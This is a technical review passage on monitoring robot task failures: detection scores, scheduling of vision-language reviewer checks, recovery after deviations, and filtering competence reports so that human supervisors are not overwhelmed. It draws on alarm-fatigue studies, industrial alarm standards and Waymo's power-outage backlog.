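FAIL-Detect reached about 76% balanced accuracy on four simulated tasks, with up to 2,000 test runs per condition. On two tasks with the real two-armed robot, it reached about 74%, with up to 50 runs per condition. A monitor with 76% balanced accuracy might, for example, catch 76% of failures and raise false alarms in 24% of successful runs. These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, so a designer who must choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The fastest scores raised their alarms before an average successful run would have finished.

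*SAFE* used 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The classifier had a ranking score of 0.87 (guessing scores 0.5) on tasks like those in its training data, but 0.64 on three tasks held back from training. In simulation, the score dropped much less, from 0.81 to 0.78.

In one simulator, successful runs stop early while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a monitor could separate them perfectly just by measuring elapsed time. To prevent this, the experimenters cut every run of a simulated task to the same length for the ranking scores.

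Each of these three papers finds that its own method does best overall, but FAIL-Detect's preferred score ranked real failures on unfamiliar tasks barely better than chance in *SAFE*'s tests. *SAFE* had adapted the score to a different kind of input, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Even so, a designer would do well to test several scores on the actual robot.

#### How early the alarms come

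An alarm at 30% of the time allowed may still come after the failure. If a run can last 60 seconds, the alarm comes at 18 seconds, which is useful if a brick slips at 25 seconds but too late if it slipped at 10.

To measure the difference, somebody has to mark when each run went wrong. For *SAFE*, people watched recordings of failed runs and marked the moment they would have taken over. With a false-alarm limit of 15%, the classifier often triggered before that moment. With one VLA, it flagged 40% of the failures after just one time step.

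An alarm that early can't be a response to a mistake, because the robot has hardly moved. It probably reflects a task or layout that the policy often fails, in which case it works more like an a priori assessment. Annotators also marked some failures late, waiting a few seconds or a few attempts when a robot froze or kept missing its grip, which makes the classifier's alarms look earlier by comparison.

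Some runs looked fine to the annotators until time ran out, because the policy was doing the right thing too slowly. *SAFE* suggests that such failures are hard for any detector to catch. AAT might detect them better, since it predicts a finishing time.

### Varying how often a reviewer checks

A vision-language model can judge situations that a single score can't capture, but running it on every chunk of actions takes a lot of compute. *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varies how often the model checks. Its system pairs π0.5, a VLA policy that stays unchanged, with GPT-6 Astra as the reviewer. The reviewer labels the stage of the task, such as gripping or placing, judges the last chunk and can correct the next one.

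For each stage, the system counts reviewed successes and failures and computes r, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. After two unbroken successes r is 0.34, and after ten it is 0.72. With n reviewed chunks, the interval between reviews is:

interval = 1 + ⌊19 × r² × min(6, n/2)⌋ chunks

This gives 3 chunks after two successes and 10 after four. A separate rule requires a review after at most 120 control steps, which is 4.8 seconds of motion or eight full chunks. From the fourth success on, that rule is the tighter limit.

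A mistake resets the review interval to a single chunk until the stage has three reviewed successes in a row. The reviewer also returns early if the scene looks unfamiliar, its last verdict was uncertain, the robot has stopped moving or the situation resembles a remembered error. That last check still applies after the robot recovers from the error. When no other rule requires a review, the system still requests one at random 3% of the time, so it can sometimes catch problems those rules miss.

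#### What the reviews cost

In four simulated tasks, the reviewer's use of tokens (units of text and image data) fell by an average of 57% between the first run and the last five. The drop was 68% for building a tower but only 31% for sorting objects, where about three-quarters of chunks still needed review. Average time per run fell from 85.5 to 52 minutes.

Those 52 minutes cover at most 44 seconds of robot motion, because the simulator pauses during each review. In one run, the robot dropped a bottle, and picking it up again took two seconds of motion and eight minutes of real time. On a real robot, a slipping bottle would hit the floor long before the first verdict. The method saves money in its present form, but it is too slow to warn of such a failure in time.

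The robot completed 63 of 65 runs. Lin and colleagues compare their average success rate of 97% with 80% for the same two models when every chunk was reviewed. The 80% comes from another team's report of only five cases per task, some in different scenes, so the comparison is weak evidence that fewer reviews improve success.

#### Recoveries

When the reviewer finds an error, it checks every chunk until it judges the error fixed. If two attempts at a local repair fail, the system can aim for a goal the robot verifiably reached earlier, such as having two of three toy rabbits in the basket. In eight runs of the sorting task, all 16 recoveries ended with the reviewer approving a return to normal checking, and all eight runs succeeded.

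In one run of the clothes-folding task, the reviewer checked 20 times and found nothing wrong, but the run failed. Each chunk can look reasonable while the whole task goes wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewer started a recovery that wasn't needed.

### What happens after a deviation

What an alarm means depends on whether the policy usually recovers from errors. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in 400 test situations from two simulators. In each, a robot had already gone off course, for example by losing its grip or knocking an object out of place. The software replayed the movements up to that point, then let a policy continue with the original instruction and a new time limit.

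Every policy did worse after a deviation than from the normal start. On the LIBERO simulator, UnifoLM fell from 98.8% to 48% and π0.5 from 94.2% to 64.4%, so UnifoLM did better than π0.5 from the normal start but worse after a deviation.

Suppose 70% of alarms signal a real deviation and 30% are false. The chance of success after an alarm is then about 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 73% for π0.5 and, by the same calculation, 63% for UnifoLM. Before the alarm, a supervisor would have had slightly more confidence in UnifoLM.

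The recovery rates don't apply directly to robots in use, because Li and colleagues kept only situations from which a set of four policies recovered in 10% to 90% of attempts. This excluded the easiest and hardest recoveries. The differences between policies are more informative than the recovery rates.

The best response to an alarm may be to switch to another policy. On the other simulator, RoboTwin, policies recovered from only 15–20% of the deviations they had caused, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58–70% of the same deviations. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the deviations came from runs that the first policy had failed. Still, the results show that many of the deviations were recoverable.

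The study also trained a vision-language model to detect deviations and tested two responses to its alarms with π0.5. Going back 30 steps at the first alarm raised recovery from 64.4% to 77%. Handing control to a specially trained policy for 30 steps raised it to 75.5%. A simulator can go back by restoring an earlier state, but a real robot can't reverse some changes, such as breaking a cup.

### From an alarm to a chance of success

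Most of these monitors flag a likely failure without giving the supervisor an updated estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task, so the wording of an alarm can be misleading. FIPER's most sensitive setting detects 91% of failures and flags 35% of successes. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the monitor flags about 9 of the 10 failures and 31 or 32 of the 90 successes. After a "failure predicted" alarm, the robot therefore still has a 78% chance of succeeding.

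If the second robot's policy succeeds only half the time, the same alarm leaves a 28% chance of success. In ET-GOA's terms, the first robot would still have something like "very good confidence" and the second "bad confidence". A monitor that reports only the alarm gives the supervisor the same message in both cases.

The score itself may contain more information than the alarm. One version of the classifier in *SAFE* produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of failure for a policy that fails half its runs, because its training gives failures and successes equal total weight, however rare failures are. One of the tested policies failed in 15% of its simulated runs. For that policy, even a well-calibrated score of 0.5 would mean a 15% risk, and a score of 0.9 would mean about 61%. A designer could calculate this correction from the policy's success record, or learn it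 from past runs, as Cao and colleagues did for AAT.

FastHarness estimates how reliable the policy is at each stage of the task, but it uses those estimates only to schedule reviews. Using them to estimate the robot's chance of finishing the task would also require the policy's recovery rate, because a failed grip lowers that chance much less if the robot usually picks the object up again.

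## Keeping reports from overwhelming the supervisor

A false trigger uses the robot's computing time, but it affects the supervisor only if the robot sends a report. The supervisor then has to stop other work, read the message, perhaps check the video, and decide whether to act. Conlon and colleagues designed ET-GOA to report after every trigger, so every false trigger also takes up the supervisor's attention.

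### Reporting only when the decision changes

A robot can instead compare each new estimate with the threshold at which the supervisor would act differently. Suppose again that the supervisor takes over if fewer than seven of ten simulated runs meet the deadline. After a trigger, the robot reassesses as usual but sends a report only if the result has crossed that threshold.

After a false trigger, the estimate can cross the boundary only because of sampling error in the ten runs. The table shows how often this happens when the robot's last estimate was above the boundary.

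| Chance of success in the world model | False triggers that produce a report |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 70% | 35% |

When a robot has a 90% chance of success, only about one in 78 false triggers reaches the supervisor. The filter is much less effective when the chance of success is near the boundary, and each false report usually leads to a second message when a later estimate moves back.

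ET-GOA's five confidence labels have four boundaries between them, and not every crossing needs a message. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests that a "fair" report could prompt the supervisor to watch more closely without taking over, which would make the boundaries on either side of "fair" useful. In the online study in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, participants gave the robot significantly more control after a "good" or "very good" report than after a "bad" or "very bad" one. A message about a change from "bad" to "very bad" might therefore have made little difference. Some participants left the robot in automatic mode after a poor report, so even a message sent at a well-chosen boundary doesn't guarantee the right response.

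The filter can also hide real problems. If debris blocks the route but is still missing from the simulator, the new estimate stays high and the supervisor gets no report. ET-GOA reports after every reassessment, so the supervisor would at least know that something had prompted one. If three triggers in a row leave the estimate unchanged, the robot could send a separate warning that its predictions keep failing.

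### Why most reports can be false

Suppose a robot's competence really degrades once in 20 hours of work, its monitor catches 95% of these changes, and it sends one false report an hour. Over 20 hours, the supervisor receives an average of 0.95 true reports and 20 false ones:

0.95 / (0.95 + 20) = 4.5%

The monitor catches almost every change, but fewer than one report in twenty is true. Catching every change would raise that share only to 4.8%. For half the reports to be true, the robot could send at most one false report every 21 hours.

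The boundary filter can reduce false reports without changing the trigger. If the robot normally has a 90% chance of success, 20 false triggers produce only about 0.26 false reports, and about 79% of reports are true as long as real faults push the estimate well below the boundary. If it normally has an 80% chance, only 28% of reports are true.

With ten such robots and one supervisor, the percentages stay the same but the number of messages grows tenfold. Without the filter, the supervisor gets a report about every six minutes and a true one about every two hours. If each report takes a minute to check, the false ones take up about ten minutes of every hour. With the filter, if the robots normally have a 90% chance of success, the supervisor gets about five reports in an eight-hour shift, about four of them true.

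### How people respond to false alarms

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance, how readily a person acts when an alarm sounds, from reliance, how willing they are to take no action while it is silent. In theory, false alarms weaken compliance (the cry-wolf effect) and missed events weaken reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate.

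The 32 student participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help, and a second had a voice alert that was always right. In the third group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. In the fourth, the alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

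| Aid | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alert | Accuracy (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The last column measures how well people told failures from normal readings, and higher is better. People with the false-alarm aid were slower and less accurate than people with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves. They also agreed with 35% of the false ones.

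The false alarms worsened users' tracking even while the alert was silent. Because this aid never missed a failure, its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. But before any alert, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 for the unaided group and 131 for the group with a perfect aid. (The paper's text seems to have swapped those last two figures.) The group with many misses averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice false alarms at once and so may come to regard the whole aid as unreliable.

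An earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to compare the same four kinds of aid in simulated drone flights. Frequent false alerts drew pilots' attention to the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

These results strongly support filtering, but they come from conditions unlike those of a search mission. More than half of the false-alarm aid's alerts were true, compared with 4.5% in the example above. Misses also did less harm in Dixon and colleagues' test than they would in a robot team. Participants had only one gauge to watch, so they caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but a supervisor can't watch ten robots that closely.

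#### Warnings from a real robot

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people take a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. Participants could leave the robot in full autonomy or switch to a mode in which they shared control, and the robot became less reliable at set points. These drops in reliability changed participants' trust and how often and when they switched modes. Participants switched more when a drop came in the middle of a run. In a 2013 follow-up, the team found that early drops sharply lowered the trust people reported during the run.

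The robot also gave a spoken warning after each wrong turn, including the number of wrong turns so far. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed 400 switches from the same experiment and found that only 39 followed a warning. In those 39 cases, people who had received more warnings responded more slowly to the latest one (a correlation of 0.475). They also trusted the robot less (−0.40), yet kept it in full autonomy for more of the run (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving.

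All of these warnings were true, so false alarms can't explain the slower responses. True warnings may also lose their effect when there are too many of them. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who is slow to switch will hear more warnings before switching.

The evidence on timing is also unclear. After a warning, people took longest to respond when reliability had dropped early in the run. But across the whole experiment, people took twice as long to leave full autonomy after a drop in the middle as after an early one. Because so few switches followed a warning, the first result could easily be the less reliable one.

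The team also writes in its project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, that feedback about the robot's status can improve trust but increases the operator's workload. A supervisor who gets more feedback about each robot therefore has less attention for the others.

### Filters for noisy estimates

A single threshold works badly when the robot's chance of success is close to it. Engineers usually set separate thresholds for lowering and restoring confidence, called hysteresis or a deadband, and require any change to last a minimum time.

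Suppose the search robot can reassess every five seconds after a trigger, using ten simulated runs each time. The supervisor would take over below 50%. For the first 25 seconds, the robot's real chance in the model is 60%. At 27 seconds, debris lowers it to 20%, and at 52 seconds, a crew clears the debris and it rises to 90%. The table compares three reporting rules on one invented sequence of estimates:

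- **Single boundary:** report every time the estimate crosses 50%.
- **Separate thresholds:** report lowered confidence at 30% or less, and restored confidence at 70% or more.
- **Minimum duration:** report only after two estimates in a row on the new side of 50%.

| Time | Estimate | Single boundary | Separate thresholds | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70% | | | |
| 5 s | 40% | Lowered | | |
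| 10 s | 60% | Restored | | |
| 15 s | 40% | Lowered | | |
| 20 s | 70% | Restored | | |
| 25 s | 60% | | | |
| 30 s | 30% | Lowered | Lowered | |
| 35 s | 20% | | | Lowered |
| 40 s | 10% | | | |
| 45 s | 40% | | | |
| 50 s | 20% | | | |
| 55 s | 80% | Restored | Restored | |
| 60 s | 90% | | | Restored |

The single boundary produces six messages, and noise alone causes the first four. Each of the other rules produces two. The separate thresholds add no delay in this sequence, but the minimum duration delays each message by five seconds.

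Over many such sequences, the minimum duration prevents slightly more false reports than the separate thresholds, but it delays correct ones longer. While the real chance is 60%, a single estimate falls below 50% about 17% of the time and to 30% or less about 5% of the time, while two estimates in a row fall below 50% about 3% of the time. When the real chance drops to 20%, the minimum duration delays the report by about five seconds on average, compared with half a second for the separate thresholds.

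With separate thresholds, a robot can be very slow to report a smaller decline. If the real chance falls to 40% and each estimate uses 100 simulated runs, only about 2% of estimates reach 30% or less. The average wait is then more than three minutes, even though the supervisor would want to take over at once. With ten runs, the wait is about 13 seconds because noise pushes more estimates past the threshold. A designer who makes the estimates more precise should therefore also narrow the gap between the thresholds.

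A minimum-duration filter needs a second estimate, which ET-GOA computes only after another trigger, so the software would have to schedule one. At 46 seconds per assessment, waiting for it could use up most of a one-minute drive, which means the filter only suits robots that can reassess quickly.

A robot can also use different rules for reporting lowered and restored confidence. A late warning usually does more harm than a late all-clear, so the robot might report a drop after one low estimate and a recovery after three good ones. In the example, the third good estimate comes at 65 seconds, ten seconds after the first, and the supervisor spends those ten seconds driving a robot that could manage alone.

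### Filters for repeated and less urgent reports

A cool-down period blocks further reports from a robot for a set time after each one. With a five-minute cool-down, a robot whose estimate is near the boundary between two labels can send at most 12 reports an hour. But if a second, unrelated fault occurs at a random moment in those five minutes, the supervisor learns of it two and a half minutes later on average. The designer can reduce the risk of this delay by letting a report through if the estimate has fallen to a worse label or the cause is different.

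Graded urgency keeps more of the information and lets the supervisor decide what can wait. Robohub's article *Building better trust between humans and machines* describes work at MIT by Yang and Shah on "likelihood alarms", which show how confident the system is and how urgent the event is. They expect such alarms to reduce the cry-wolf effect. For the search robot, a loud alert might mean that the supervisor should stop it immediately, and a quiet one that it could finish ten seconds late. Grading adds no delay to urgent reports, but an urgent report graded too low may wait a long time. The grades also lose their value if designers mark too much as urgent. In a thesis on one company's alarm data, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit.

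The least intrusive option is to silently update a display like ET-GOA's. How soon the supervisor notices a change depends on when they look at it. Someone who spends 12 seconds on each of ten robots in turn will notice a change after a minute on average. That delay is acceptable when competence declines slowly and the deadline is far off, but much too long when a robot is about to drive off a ledge.

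### Rules from industrial alarm management

Operators in chemical plants and refineries had too many alarms long before robot supervisors did. The two main guides in their industry are the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British publication EEMUA 191 (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024). Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains that ISA-18.2 builds on EEMUA 191 and has an international counterpart, IEC 62682.

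Guidance from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws on both guides and describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a report that the robot still has "very good confidence" is not an alarm and belongs on the quiet display. Guidance from ISA, the International Society of Automation, lists deadbands and delay times among an alarm's basic settings. In plants, these serve as the separate thresholds and minimum durations.

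The guides also give rates to compare a system with:

| Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1 in ten minutes, on average | Very likely to be acceptable |
| 2 in ten minutes, on average | The most an operator can manage |
| More than 10 in ten minutes | An alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below 5 |

The first two come from ISA-18.2, as the equipment maker Emerson summarises it, and the third from IChemE's guidance. The flood definition uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving flood status, so that an operator's screen doesn't switch back and forth at every tenth alarm.

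Ten unfiltered robots would send an average of about 1.75 reports in ten minutes, which is within the manageable limit even though more than 95% of them are false. Meeting the benchmark is therefore not enough, because it measures how many alarms arrive but not how many are worth acting on. Emerson describes a control room with four new alarms in ten minutes. Over 20 minutes, the operators acknowledged all eight but acted on only two. A robot team could also record how many reports lead the supervisor to act.

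The target rates are rules of thumb, based largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote the guides, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. That experience comes from plants, where an alarm usually means that a measurement passed a fixed limit. Under ISA's guidance, designers also work out in advance the consequence of each alarm and the operator's response.

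A robot's report is a prediction about ground that may be new to everyone, so it is harder to check. The response can also take much longer. If each takeover lasts three minutes, 12 an hour would occupy the supervisor for 36 minutes, leaving the other nine robots unwatched during that time. For teams that often need takeovers, a sensible limit is probably well below the plant figure, and it would be better to base it on the minutes of work that reports create than on their number.

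### When many robots ask at once

Relying on an average rate also assumes that reports arrive independently. If the ten unfiltered robots sent reports independently, more than ten reports would arrive in only about one in 400,000 ten-minute periods. But robots that share a site, a map or a software version can all run into trouble at the same time.

A power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 led to a backlog of requests from Waymo's self-driving taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. In some cases, the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet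 After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is unclear how much of the congestion came from the backlog. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A confirmation request differs from a competence report, but both need a person's attention.

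Suppose one supervisor looks after ten search robots and needs two minutes to deal with each request. The supervisor can handle 30 requests an hour, so one an hour from each robot is easily manageable. Then dust spreads across the site, and every robot needs help after every ten minutes of driving. Ten moving robots would send 60 requests an hour, twice what the supervisor can handle, so a queue grows until about five robots are standing still and the five still driving send only 30 requests an hour. Each request now takes about ten minutes to resolve, including the two minutes of help.

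Grouping requests by cause would help more than filtering each robot's requests separately, which wouldn't prevent the overload because every request in the example is genuine. If the software recognises that ten requests have the same cause, the supervisor can settle them all with one decision, such as telling every robot to slow down until the dust clears. The software can avoid delaying the first request by sending it immediately and adding later ones to the same message.

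Grouping can go wrong if one of the robots has a different problem. A robot with a broken camera might appear to be affected by the dust like the others and receive an instruction that doesn't help it. The grouped message should therefore list the robots and mark any whose readings differ from the rest.

Some problems also need a coordinated response. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, some of the stranded taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

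Waymo mainly responded by reducing the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. During the outage it also paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. A robot team could similarly send one robot's confirmed finding about the dust to the other nine, so that they can correct their world models before they have to ask.
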